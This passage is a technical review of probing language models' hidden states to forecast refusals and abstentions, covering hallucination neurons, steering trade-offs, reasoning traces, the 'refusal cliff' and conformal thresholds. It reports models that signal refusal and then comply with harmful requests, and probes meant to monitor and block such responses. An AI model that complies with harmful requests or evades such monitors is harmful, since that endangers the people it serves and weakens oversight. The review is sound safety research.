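| Answerable question | +1.43 (1,696 questions) | +1.56 (641 questions) |
| Unanswerable question | −1.82 (780 questions) | −1.47 (252 questions) |

The direction separates answerable from unanswerable questions almost perfectly, but it hardly separates the questions the model answered from those it declined. Among the unanswerable questions, the ones the model answered look slightly more unanswerable than the ones it declined. Using the direction to predict abstention would give a balanced accuracy of at most about 48%, no better than guessing.

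The mismatch may arise partly because Llama doesn't know the answers to some answerable questions, so many of its 641 abstentions on them could be justified. Not all 780 answers are hallucinations either, because a model can discuss SelfAware's subjective and hypothetical questions without inventing facts. A small language model produced the labels, and only 15 of them were checked by hand.

### Neurons associated with hallucination

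Kazei found no marker of hallucination before the answer, but one may appear while the model writes it. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for such a marker among the neurons of six open models. A neuron here is a single unit in a layer's feed-forward network, which processes each token position separately.

They sampled ten responses to each of many trivia questions and kept 1,000 questions that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without abstaining. For each neuron, they measured the size of its contribution relative to the layer's whole output:

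contribution = ||neuron's output|| / ||layer's total output||

They averaged this over the tokens that stated the answer, such as a name or a date, then fitted a logistic regression with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. They called the neurons with positive weights *H-Neurons*, which made up less than 0.1% of each model's neurons. On new trivia questions, classifiers built on H-Neurons detected hallucinations with 70 to 84% accuracy, compared with 56 to 68% for classifiers built on the same number of random neurons.

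This method measures the answer itself, so it can detect hallucinations but not predict them. Its results on invented entities are the most relevant to abstention, because questions about them have no correct answer and the truthful responses were presumably abstentions or corrections. Accuracy on these questions ranged from 97% for Llama 3.3 70B to 43% for Llama 3.1 8B, which is worse than guessing.

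Gao and colleagues then multiplied the activity of the H-Neurons by factors from 0 to 3. Stronger activity generally made models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading passages, give up correct answers under criticism and comply with harmful requests. They conclude that these neurons encode over-compliance, a tendency to give users what they ask for at the expense of truth or safety. If so, hallucination and compliance with harmful requests would share a cause, and suppressing the neurons should increase both abstentions and safety refusals.

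Two later studies reproduced the detection but found little causal effect on factual errors. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) built similar classifiers for five models and six domains, including law, finance and code. The average AUROC was 0.783 within a domain but 0.563 across domains. Switching the neurons off changed the hallucination rate by 0.2 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

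The poor transfer may make hallucinations look more different across domains than they are. Several of the tasks asked for a label, such as whether a sentence about finance is positive or whether code is vulnerable, and every wrong label counted as a hallucination. If a model calls code "safe" too often, a classifier could do well on that task by detecting the answer "safe", which would not help it on trivia questions.

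Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the analysis on Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. For Gemma, the AUROC was 0.81 on trivia and 0.97 on biomedical questions, but 0.63 on questions from Google searches. But 19 of the 22 neurons selected across the three datasets had a correlation stronger than 0.7 with neurons that the method had left out. When neurons carry nearly the same information, the penalty keeps one more or less arbitrarily, so a short list does not mean that the signal is confined to those neurons.

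Switching off Gemma's selected neurons lowered its trivia accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%, compared with 48.2% for random neurons from the same layers. Cavus and colleagues treat the drop as confirming a causal effect. But if the neurons caused hallucinations, one might expect switching them off to raise accuracy, or at least not lower it. The drop could instead reflect extra abstentions, which accuracy alone cannot distinguish from wrong answers because the grading counted an explicit refusal as incorrect.

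The studies do not directly contradict one another, because Gao and colleagues measured compliance while the later studies measured factual errors. The evidence best supports H-Neurons as a marker of some hallucinations during the answer, but whether they cause hallucinations remains uncertain.

### What reducing hallucinations costs

*The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* found that making Llama 3 8B more truthful also made it comply with more harmful requests. A small add-on trained to produce incorrect answers gave a direction towards hallucination, and steering the model in the opposite direction improved its scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The increase in harmful compliance is the opposite of what we would expect if over-compliance caused both problems, because making the model more truthful should then also make it safer.

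| Strength of push away from hallucination | TruthfulQA accuracy | Unsafe responses to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.4% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% |

Pushing a model's activations far along a direction can weaken refusals just by disrupting the model, but disruption alone would be unlikely to improve factual accuracy. The direction might instead make the model more likely to share information it has learned. The model would then correctly answer more questions about facts it has learned, but would also comply with more requests for dangerous instructions. Its responses would not necessarily improve on questions about facts it never learned, where the truthful response is to abstain.

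The two results can both be right because "reducing hallucination" can refer to different changes. Making a model less inclined to satisfy every request should make it decline more often, in both ways, while making it state what it knows may make it decline less often.

Training a model to abstain more can also make it decline questions it had answered correctly. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to decline questions on which it had produced unassociated hallucinations, while keeping its correct answers to other questions. On new questions, it declined 82% of those that had led to unassociated hallucinations, 28% of those that had led to associated ones, and 29.5% of those it had previously answered correctly. It thus declined questions that had led to associated hallucinations about as often as those it had answered correctly, as the similar hidden states of the two groups would suggest.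 Training directly on associated hallucinations raised the 28% figure only to 33%.

The same drawback can appear in much larger models. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) cites a HalluLens benchmark result in which Llama 3.1 405B had the lowest hallucination rate on the questions it attempted in one factual task, but declined 56.77% of the questions that had answers. A model can therefore have a low hallucination rate because it declines often, even if it is no better at identifying which answers are wrong.

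The conflict with safety may be easier to avoid. The components mentioned earlier that contribute to both hallucination and refusal are attention heads. A head can write several directions into the hidden state, so two behaviours can use the same head without depending on the same signal. The remedy in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* uses sparse autoencoders to find the directions for refusal in these heads. During further training, if *g* is the proposed update and Π(*g*) is the part of it that lies along those directions, the model receives only

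*g*′ = *g* − Π(*g*)

After training on harmless commonsense questions, the protected Llama 3 8B gave unsafe responses to fewer than 1% of harmful requests and scored slightly higher on TruthfulQA than before.

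## Models that reason before they answer

A reasoning model writes a *reasoning trace*, often thousands of tokens long, before its final answer. This trace separates the last prompt token from the answer. Two traces sampled from the same prompt can lead to different answers, and longer outputs are generally harder to predict.

A forecast made "before the model answers" can come before the reasoning trace, partway through it, or between the trace and the final answer. Later forecasts have more information but save less computation. Suppose a model refuses a request after 60% of the traces it might write and complies after the rest. Even the best forecast from the prompt alone would be right only 60% of the time. If the outcome depends on the trace's first sentence, a probe that reads the model's internal state just after that sentence could be right nearly every time.

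A reading of the model's internal state late in its reasoning trace is also weaker evidence of when the model decided whether to answer. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that can choose not to act, points out that the state at the end of a trace may just contain information copied from the trace's text.

### How much the trace changes the outcome

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) tested four open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. Three are *distilled*, or trained to imitate a larger model's outputs. OpenAI trained the fourth, GPT-OSS 20B, with reinforcement learning and explicitly taught it to reason about safety policies. For each of 2,446 harmful or borderline prompts, each model wrote five reasoning traces, then five final responses from each trace. An automatic judge scored every response from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance).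 If the trace affects whether a model complies, scores should vary less among responses that share a trace than among all 25 responses to a prompt.

| Model | Standard deviation, same prompt | Standard deviation, same prompt and trace | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 0.212 | 0.108 | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 0.230 | 0.118 | 49% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.105 | 0.065 | 38% |
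| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.045 | 0.003 | 93% |

Some of the reduction comes from the method, because a standard deviation computed from five responses tends to be smaller than one computed from 25. If a model fully complied with a request 10% of the time regardless of its trace, the expected standard deviation would be about 0.28 for 25 responses and 0.17 for five, a reduction of 38%. If it complied half the time, the reduction would be 12%. The average for Qwen3 is therefore weak evidence that its traces matter, but the average for GPT-OSS is strong evidence.

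The evidence is clearer for individual prompts. When asked for help with identity theft, the distilled Llama complied in all ten responses after each of two reasoning traces and refused in all ten after each of the other three. Yamaguchi and colleagues took 32 such prompts for this model and 32 for GPT-OSS, cut the traces after each sentence, and had the model that wrote each trace complete it ten times from each cut. The first sentence often fixed the outcome in the distilled Llama, while the outcome became fixed more gradually in GPT-OSS.

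Small differences in that first sentence had large effects. The distilled Llama's average compliance score was 0.98 when its trace began with the model trying to work out how someone might commit identity theft, and 0 when it began by noting that someone was asking how to do so. The same two openings gave scores of 1.00 and 0.13 in the distilled Qwen, which was trained from the same larger model. In most of the published examples, the models refused when the opening mentioned another person's request and were more likely to comply when it treated the task as the model's own. A probe at the last prompt token might estimate how likely each opening is, but it cannot determine which one the model will sample.

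These prompts are unusual because Yamaguchi and colleagues selected ones whose outcomes depended on the trace. The low averages for Qwen3 and GPT-OSS show that most prompts led to much the same outcome every time. That doesn't prove that the models decided before reasoning, since each trace could have led them to the same conclusion. But if a prompt always leads to a refusal, a probe can learn to predict the refusal from the prompt, even if the model only decides while reasoning.

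### What a probe can read before the trace

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found that a linear probe on the top-layer state at the first token of the reasoning trace predicted refusal well. They tested Qwen3 8B, GPT-OSS 20B and two other open models of similar size. The probe's AUROC was 0.84 to 0.95 when they scored harmful and harmless prompts separately, so it was not just telling the two kinds apart. The signal was weak through most of the user's request and rose sharply at the end of the prompt.

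Their control for wording was weak because it used only the first word of the reasoning trace. That word predicted little, perhaps because a model tends to start its traces in the same few ways. A word-counting classifier on the prompt would better test what the hidden states add.

Ri and colleagues also cut traces short and sampled eight final responses from each cut. With *q* as the share of refusals, they measured disagreement as

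4*q*(1 − *q*)

which is 0 when all the responses agree and 1 when they split evenly. The average was already below 0.2 after a fifth of the trace. If every cut were alike, 0.2 would mean that about one response in 20 differed from the rest. However, the model responded immediately after each cut, so the test shows how settled the outcome was if the reasoning stopped there. It says less about what further reasoning might have changed.

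In a more direct comparison, turning reasoning on changed the majority outcome for 3 to 30% of prompts, depending on the model and the kind of prompt. No model became better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The reasoning traces sometimes switched between arguments for refusing and for complying. A reader could easily take these switches for changes of mind, but 71 to 92% of them had no detectable effect on the final response.

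Decisions about tool use follow a similar pattern. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, predicted whether Qwen3 4B and GLM-Z1 9B would call a tool, on benchmarks that include requests that none of the available tools can satisfy. Before the reasoning trace began, the AUROC was above 0.90 in every test. It dipped about 5% of the way through the trace and was close to 1 at the end.

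Ri and colleagues also found that refusals and compliant responses were harder to separate in the middle of the trace than at either end, probably because a mid-trace state mostly reflects the words the model is writing. At the end of the prompt and the end of the trace, every example has the same formatting tokens, which makes the states easier to compare.

*Why2Speak*, by contrast, found that a model's decision formed late in its traces. It used probes at four points in the traces to predict decisions within families of related cases. Comparing related cases may remove differences in topic that an early probe could otherwise use.

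### The refusal cliff

A model can also appear ready to refuse throughout its trace and then comply. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on 256 examples, each either a refusal of a harmful request or a normal response to ordinary chat. They applied it at every token as ten open reasoning models handled harmful requests, and called its output the refusal score.

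In models that often complied with harmful requests, the score rose, stayed high for most of the trace, and dropped sharply at the last few tokens, which are the fixed formatting tokens that close the trace. Models with better safety records, such as Phi-4-Reasoning, showed little or no drop. The drop was larger in deeper layers. Cutting the reasoning short made the drop smaller and led to more refusals.

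Yin and colleagues interpret the high score as an intention to refuse that something later suppresses. Their causal evidence for suppression is that switching off about 3% of the attention heads, chosen because they lowered the score at the end, reduced the rate of harmful responses to below 10%.

The evidence for an earlier intention is weaker. The probe was trained on refusals of harmful requests and normal responses to harmless ones, so it may partly detect harm. In that case, the model may never have formed an intention to refuse, and the cliff could be a change in what the states encode, from harmfulness to refusal, like the one Zhao and colleagues found in ordinary chat models.

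On either reading, a forecast from the middle of the trace would be wrong for the models that most need monitoring, because it would predict a refusal shortly before the model complied. Waiting until the trace ends avoids this error and still leaves time to block the response, but the model must generate the whole trace first.

### Predicting a safe response from a partial trace

In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) trained probes to predict whether a model's final response would be safe, which here means a refusal. They used only harmful requests, so a probe could not succeed by detecting harm. The models had 7 to 32 billion parameters, and their developers had trained them to reason but given them no further safety training.

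With the complete trace, the probe had an F1 score of 69% for one 7-billion-parameter model. GPT-4.1-nano, which read the trace's text, scored 52%, and random guessing scored 27%. In one trace, the model wrote that the request was illegal and that it should not answer, and then it answered. Seven graduate students also did worse than the probe on a sample of 60 examples. Those who had studied labelled examples did worse than those who had not, apparently because they picked up irrelevant cues such as the trace's length.

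In a test with partial traces, F1 rose roughly linearly from about 50% with none of the trace to 75–80% with all of it. Chan and colleagues conclude that a reliable forecast needs about half the trace. Training these probes on complete traces doesn't explain their poor early results, since probes trained specifically to forecast from early points generally did worse.

This result looks much less favourable to early forecasts than that of Ri and colleagues, perhaps partly because the measures and models differ. F1 depends on how common safe responses are and AUROC does not, so the scores are not comparable. Models with little safety training may also have a weaker tendency to refuse at the start, so that the outcome depends more on the trace.

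### Recognising a flawed question and answering anyway

Reasoning can reveal that a question is unanswerable without making the model abstain. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics problems with missing or contradictory information. The prompt instructed the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable. Instead, the models often invented the missing information or kept reasoning until they reached the 10,000-token limit.

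Liu and colleagues interrupted these failed traces at several points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the traces that had run out of tokens, the model abstained at least once. Because some abstentions could occur by chance over many interruptions, they also asked the models to explain why the problem was unanswerable, and the models often did so correctly. But this request reveals that the problem has a flaw, so a correct explanation shows that the model can find the flaw when told to look for it, not that it had already noticed.

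The hidden states are better evidence. Probes trained to separate answerable from unanswerable problems became more accurate as the reasoning trace went on, exceeding 80% by the end for most models. These forecasts averaged the probe's output over all the tokens so far, unlike most forecasts that use only the prompt.

Liu and colleagues then used the probe to intervene. At the end of each segment of reasoning, the system checked whether the averaged score had passed a threshold. If it had, the system inserted a warning that the question might lack information, told the model to reply "I don't know" if it did, and encouraged an early end to the reasoning. The results on 284 unanswerable and 284 answerable problems were:

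| Model | Abstained on unanswerable problems | Correct on answerable problems | Fewer tokens on unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 16.9% → 60.9% | 62.0% → 60.9% | 52% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 21.1% → 73.9% | 69.7% → 67.3% | 54% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | 37.0% → 74.3% | 70.4% → 68.0% | 31% |
| Qwen3 8B | 47.2% → 75.3% | 60.9% → 61.6% | 34% |
| Qwen3 14B | 54.2% → 78.2% | 66.6% → 65.0% | 38% |

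The warning contributed more than the early stop. For the distilled Llama, stopping early without the warning raised abstention only to 26.1% and increased the share of invented answers from 27.8% to 33.4%, perhaps because the model guessed when it had to answer sooner.

The probe's timing also seems to help. With the distilled Qwen 7B, abstention reached 73.9% when the probe triggered the intervention, but only 41.6% when an intermediate answer of "I don't know" triggered it. A comparison with a random trigger, like the one Wagner used for false premises, would show more clearly how much the probe adds to the warning's effect.

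### Stopping when the text sounds uncertain

The trace itself may contain enough warning signs to make a probe unnecessary. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, compared traces for solvable problems with traces for versions that lacked information. They collected 102 words and phrases that indicated uncertainty, such as "impossible to determine". Their main rule works as follows:

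1. Every 250 tokens, divide the number of these phrases so far by the number of tokens so far.
2. For a set of solvable problems, record the highest value in each trace.
3. Set a threshold that only about 5% of these traces exceed.
4. Stop any new trace that exceeds it.

Averaged over 12 models, the rule stopped 49 to 75% of traces for unanswerable problems in four mathematics benchmarks, and 3 to 6% of traces for solvable ones. It saved 41 to 70% of the tokens on the unanswerable problems. It did worst on the benchmark with the shortest traces, many of which ended before the first check.

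Xie and colleagues also compared the rule with probes like those of Liu and colleagues. Both methods used thresholds set on the same collection of school mathematics problems. The table shows the share of traces that each method stopped for Qwen3 14B.

| Benchmark | Probe (unanswerable / solvable) | Phrase count (unanswerable / solvable) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM-MC, similar to the problems used for the threshold | 88% / 6% | 88% / 4% |
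| UMWP, other word problems | 68% / 3% | 69% / 7% |
| MiP, missing premises | 94% / 40% | 83% / 6% |
| MMLU, mathematics questions | 95% / 41% | 86% / 6% |

On the last two benchmarks, the probe would have interrupted two in five solvable problems. The hidden states may not be the cause, however. Xie and colleagues also tried a simpler probe that uses only the direction most strongly associated with the label. With two groups, that direction is the difference between their means, apart from any rescaling of the inputs. For a distilled 14-billion-parameter model on MMLU, the simpler probe stopped 87% of unanswerable and 2% of solvable problems, better than the phrase count's 76% and 3%. For Qwen3 14B, it still stopped 13% of the solvable ones.

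Text is therefore competitive with hidden states for detecting unanswerable problems, though it predicted safe responses poorly in the study by Chan and colleagues. This may be because models openly discuss missing information, while a remark that a request is harmful reveals little about whether they will comply. The tests also differed, since Chan and colleagues mostly trained and tested their probes on prompts from the same benchmark. Counting phrases works without access to hidden states but requires the full reasoning trace, which some companies hide.

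### Early forecasts compared with late ones

Only two of these studies compare forecasts made before and after the trace on the same task with the same measure. In the others, differences in accuracy may reflect the task instead of the timing of the forecast.

| Time of forecast | Refusal (Ri and colleagues) | Safe response (Chan and colleagues) | Tool call (Esakkiraja and colleagues) | Computation it can save |
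|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the trace or at its first token | AUROC 0.84 to 0.95 | F1 about 50% | AUROC above 0.90 | Nearly all of the trace, and the response |
| Halfway through | Weaker separation than at the start | F1 about 63 to 65%, if the rise is linear | Not directly comparable | Half of the trace, and the response |
| End of the trace | Separation recovers | F1 75 to 80% | AUROC close to 1 | The response only |

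The overall reduction in tokens also depends on how many questions are unanswerable. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the distilled Llama used 52% fewer tokens on unanswerable problems but only 9% fewer on answerable ones. If one problem in ten were unanswerable, the total reduction would be about 15%.

All the evidence here on predicting refusals and abstentions from hidden states comes from open models with at most 32 billion parameters. The closest evidence from much larger models is about predicting which answer a model will give. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B on multiple-choice questions. Linear probes on single tokens did little better than chance, so the team used probes that combine the states of many tokens.

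On general-knowledge questions, these probes could predict the final answer early in the trace. On graduate-level science questions, they started near chance and improved as the reasoning progressed. Stopping the reasoning once the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on the general-knowledge questions and up to 30% on the science questions, with similar accuracy.

On the general-knowledge questions, the answer was also readable earlier in the full DeepSeek-R1 than in its small distilled versions. If the same is true of declining to answer, forecasts made before the reasoning trace could work better in large models than the studies of small ones suggest, at least on easy cases.

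## Turning a score into a decision: thresholds, calibration and guarantees

A probe produces a score, so a system that uses one also needs a threshold above which it acts. The right threshold depends on how serious each kind of mistake is and on how well the scores match the actual rates of refusal or abstention. Any guarantee about the system's accuracy also depends on how the operator chose the threshold.

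### The cost of a wrong answer

Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs *c* and declining costs *d*. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, answering costs (1 − *p*)*c* on average. Answering is cheaper than declining when

(1 − *p*)*c* < *d*, which means *p* > 1 − *d*/*c*

With *c* = 10 and *d* = 2, the threshold is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. At *p* = 0.9, the expected loss is 1 for answering and 2 for declining, so the system should answer. At *p* = 0.7, the expected loss for answering rises to 3, so it should decline.

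*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) credits this approach to Chow's (1970) work on pattern recognition. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, and the probability needs to be accurate only near the threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, for example, it makes no difference whether *p* is above 0.88 or above 0.96 (*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, 2020).

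Kalai and colleagues use a threshold of *L*/(1 + *L*) for a test on which a wrong answer loses *L* points. This is a special case with *c* = 1 + *L* and *d* = 1.

The rule also applies to a probe that forecasts whether a model will decline. Here *p* is the probability that the forecast is right, and *d* is the penalty for running the model to find out. If a wrong forecast is as bad as 20 runs of the model, the system should trust the probe only when *p* is above 0.95.

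It can be hard to put a number on how bad an error or an abstention is. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of an autopilot deciding when to hand control back to the driver. An operator who cannot supply these numbers can instead fix a minimum accuracy and maximise coverage, or fix a minimum coverage and maximise accuracy.

### Risk and coverage on ten questions

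Selective risk is the share of wrong answers among the questions a system answers, or 1 minus selective accuracy. The table below ranks ten invented questions by the forecast probability that the model's answer is right. Each row shows what happens if the system answers that question and all those above it. The last column uses the penalties from the example, 10 for an error and 2 for declining.

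| Score | Model's answer | Coverage | Wrong answers so far | Selective risk | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | Right | 10% | 0 | 0% | 18 |
| 0.95 | Right | 20% | 0 | 0% | 16 |
| 0.93 | Right | 30% | 0 | 0% | 14 |
| 0.90 | Wrong | 40% | 1 | 25% | 22 |
| 0.86 | Right | 50% | 1 | 20% | 20 |
| 0.81 | Right | 60% | 1 | 17% | 18 |
| 0.74 | Right | 70% | 1 | 14% | 16 |
| 0.66 | Wrong | 80% | 2 | 25% | 24 |
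| 0.58 | Right | 90% | 2 | 22% | 22 |
| 0.52 | Wrong | 100% | 3 | 30% | 30 |

A *risk-coverage curve* plots risk against coverage. Here the curve ends much higher than it starts, but it rises and falls along the way because each wrong answer raises the risk and each right answer lowers it.

The cost rule's threshold of 0.8 gives a total cost of 18, compared with 30 for answering everything and 20 for declining everything. A threshold of 0.93 would have lowered the total to 14, but with only ten questions, the best threshold depends on where a single error falls among the scores.

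An operator who wants at least 80% accuracy could lower the threshold to 0.74 and let the model answer seven questions. Requiring at least 90% would cut that to three.

Even with a perfect ranking, a system must abstain on some questions if the model's error rate is above the operator's limit. If a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right and the operator tolerates errors in 10% of the answers given, the system can answer those 700 and at most 77 others, so it must decline at least 223. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) derives a lower bound on abstention that holds for any data distribution.

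### Good rankings with bad probabilities

The scores in the table have an AUROC of 0.76, since a right answer scores above a wrong one in 16 of the 21 pairs. Halving every score would leave the ranking unchanged, so the AUROC and the risk-coverage curve would stay the same. But the highest score would then be 0.49, so a system with a threshold of 0.8 would decline every question. AUROC measures only the ranking, whereas the cost rule requires *calibrated* scores, which means, for example, that about 80% of the questions scoring about 0.8 should be answered correctly.

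There are two common measures of how well probabilities match outcomes. If *p*ᵢ is the forecast for question *i*, and *y*ᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the *Brier score* is the mean squared error over *n* questions:

Brier score = (1/*n*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

The *expected calibration error* sorts the forecasts into bins, such as 0.5 to 0.75 and 0.75 to 1. For each bin, it takes the gap between the average forecast and the share of right answers, then averages the gaps, weighting each bin *b* by the number of questions *n*_b in it:

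Expected calibration error = Σ (*n*_b/*n*) × |share right in *b* − average forecast in *b*|

Lower is better for both. With bins a quarter wide, the ten questions give these results:

| Measure | Original scores | Halved scores |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Brier score | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.09 | 0.30 |

A forecaster with a low calibration error is not necessarily useful. If it gave all ten questions a probability of 0.7, its calibration error would be 0 because seven of the answers are right, but its scores could not be used to choose which questions to decline. Its Brier score would be 0.21, worse than the original scores' 0.18, because the Brier score also depends on how well the forecaster separates right answers from wrong ones. Calibration error also changes with the choice of bins, so results from different papers are comparable only if they use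 the same bins.

Ashok and May found a clear case of poor calibration on the question set CosmosQA. Probes applied to a token early in the question predicted the model's eventual answer hardly better than chance, yet they had about the same confidence as probes at the end of the prompt, which did much better.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's cost rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities are inaccurate, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Separate thresholds could help if a probe is overconfident when predicting "will decline" but not "will answer".

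Another remedy is to recalibrate the scores by fitting a curve that maps each score to the frequency observed in labelled examples. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method needs only a ranking, not probabilities, and uses labelled examples to find a threshold that meets a target error rate.

### When the questions change

A threshold that works on one set of questions may fail on another, even if the forecaster ranks the questions in each set equally well. For example, a threshold might let through 90% of the questions a model would get right and 10% of those it would get wrong. The two datasets below differ only in how many questions the model can answer.

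| Dataset | Model would be right | Model would be wrong | Let through (right + wrong) | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 500 | 450 + 50 | 10% |
| B | 200 | 800 | 180 + 80 | 31% |

An operator who chose the threshold on dataset A would get three times the expected error rate on dataset B. If only the mix of answerable and unanswerable questions has changed, and the operator knows the new mix, they can correct the probabilities with arithmetic. On dataset A, the odds that an accepted answer is right are 9 to 1. The ratio of answerable to unanswerable questions for this model falls from 1:1 on dataset A to 1:4 on dataset B, so the odds on dataset B are 9 to 4, a probability of 69%.

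Often the scores shift as well, as they did for Lavi and colleagues' detector of unanswerable questions, and then this correction is not enough.

The same problem may have affected Ashok and May's attempt to skip a model's written reasoning. When they trained and calibrated probes on the same datasets as the test questions, the system cut computation by 65% on average and accuracy rose by about half a percentage point. When they used only other datasets, it cut computation by 81%, but accuracy fell by 2.3 points. Thresholds too lenient for the new questions would produce this pattern, because the system would act on the probes' predictions more often and those predictions would be wrong more often. However, the second test covered only two of the five types of task, so the averages are not directly comparable.

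### What conformal prediction guarantees

*Conformal prediction* is a way to attach a guarantee to any classifier's output. It predicts a set of labels instead of a single one. For a probe that forecasts whether a model will decline, the set can contain "decline", "answer", both or neither. The usual version has four steps:

1. Collect *n* labelled examples that played no part in training the probe.
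2. For each example, compute a score *s*, which is 1 minus the probability that the probe gave to the true label. A high *s* means that the probe did badly.
3. Choose a tolerated miss rate *α*. Sort the scores, and let *q* be the one at position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up, counting from the smallest.
4. For a new prompt, include every label to which the probe gives a probability of at least 1 − *q*.

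The set is guaranteed to contain the true label with probability at least 1 − *α*. With 99 examples and *α* = 10%, *q* is the 90th smallest score. When the new prompt's score is ranked with the other 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the true label is in the set.

This argument holds even for a poor probe, which produces larger sets. But it requires *exchangeable* data, meaning that every ordering of the 99 examples and the new prompt is equally probable. Independent draws from a single source meet this condition. Real use can violate it, for instance if attackers invent new jailbreaks to get around a detector, or if a developer updates the model after the operator has collected the examples.

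The guarantee also covers all cases together, including those where the set contains both labels and so is no help. Suppose that *q* is 0.7, so the set includes any label with a probability of at least 0.3. A prompt for which the probe gives 55% to "decline" and 45% to "answer" then gets both labels. The results for 1,000 prompts might be:

| Predicted set | Cases | Sets that contain the true label |
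|---|---|---|
| Both labels | 600 | 600 |
| One label | 400 | 300 |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 |

The sets contain the true label 90% of the time, as guaranteed. But the probe commits to a forecast only when the set has one label, and only 75% of those forecasts are right. The word "coverage" can obscure this difference because in conformal prediction it means the share of sets that contain the true label (90% here), while in selective prediction it means the share of cases where the system commits to a forecast (40%).

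If a share *m* of the sets have a single label, the error rate among them can be as high as *α*/*m*. In the example, that is 0.1/0.4, or 25%. If a probe made a forecast for only 15% of prompts, as Ashok and May's did on the KnownUnknown questions, a 90% guarantee over all sets would allow 67% of those forecasts to be wrong.

Some conformal methods give a separate guarantee for each true label, but this does not bound the accuracy of each kind of decision either. *Dual-Threshold Conformal Deferral for Trustworthy Security Alert Triage* (2026) describes a system that uses one threshold to escalate security alerts and another to close them, limiting the share of harmless alerts escalated and the share of real threats closed. If 100 of 10,000 alerts are real threats, escalating 5% of the harmless ones produces 495 false alarms. Even if the system also escalated all 100 threats, 83% of its escalations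 would be false alarms.

### Ashok and May's threshold

In the preprint of *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May describe standard conformal prediction but then choose their threshold in a different way. They look at the labelled validation examples on which the probe's higher probability is at least *q*, and require

correct forecasts among these examples / number of these examples ≥ 0.9

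They use the lowest *q* that meets this condition. If no *q* does, the system always runs the model. For the ten questions above, *q* would be 0.93.

This rule has an advantage over standard conformal prediction because it targets accuracy on the cases where the probe makes a prediction. It also gives the highest coverage that the validation data allow. Ashok and May describe the result as a provable guarantee, but the conformal theorem does not provide one for this rule.

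Their notation obscures the gap because *α* has two meanings. In the theorem they quote, *α* is the tolerated error rate, and they state that a forecast is right with probability at least 1 − *α*. In their own rule, *α* is the required accuracy, set to 0.9. With that value, the stated guarantee would be only 10% accuracy. Consistent notation would not close the gap, because the theorem is about how often prediction sets contain the true label across all cases.

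One weakness of the rule is that validation accuracy can be high by chance. Suppose the probe commits on 50 validation examples and gets 45 right, exactly 90%. A probe with a true accuracy of 85% would do at least that well 22% of the time.

Trying many thresholds makes this worse. If a probe is right 85% of the time however confident it is, no threshold can reach 90% accuracy, so the rule should reject them all. But whenever the probe is right about its most confident validation example, a threshold that admits only that example has a measured accuracy of 100%. The rule therefore accepts some threshold at least 85% of the time, and the forecasts that pass it are still only 85% accurate. With many validation examples, the accepted threshold usually lets few cases through, which limits the harm but does not restore the guarantee.

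When Ashok and May predicted whether a model would follow a fixed data format, accuracy on one dataset was 84%, below the 90% target. The shortfall could be due to chance, particularly as the probe committed to a prediction in few cases, but the 90% target is then not a guaranteed minimum, because a probe can miss it by chance.

The NeurIPS abstract of *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* still claims "provable bounds on the estimation error" of the probes, but the rule in the preprint does not justify such a bound on the accuracy of committed forecasts. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) uses a similar procedure to choose when a model should answer, based on held-out data, but explicitly does not claim a conformal guarantee for the resulting error rate.

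### The missing step

To guarantee accuracy on committed cases, a method has to allow for luck in the validation data and for the number of thresholds it tries. Geifman and El-Yaniv do both. For each threshold, they count the *k* errors among the *m* examples that pass, then find the error rate *b* at which so few errors would be improbable:

Σ (*m* choose *j*) *b*ʲ(1 − *b*)ᵐ⁻ʲ = *δ*, summed over *j* = 0 to *k*

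Here *δ* is the accepted chance that the true error rate is above *b*. With 5 errors in 50 cases and *δ* = 10%, *b* is about 17.8%. So although 90% of the forecasts were correct, they support a claim of only about 82% accuracy.

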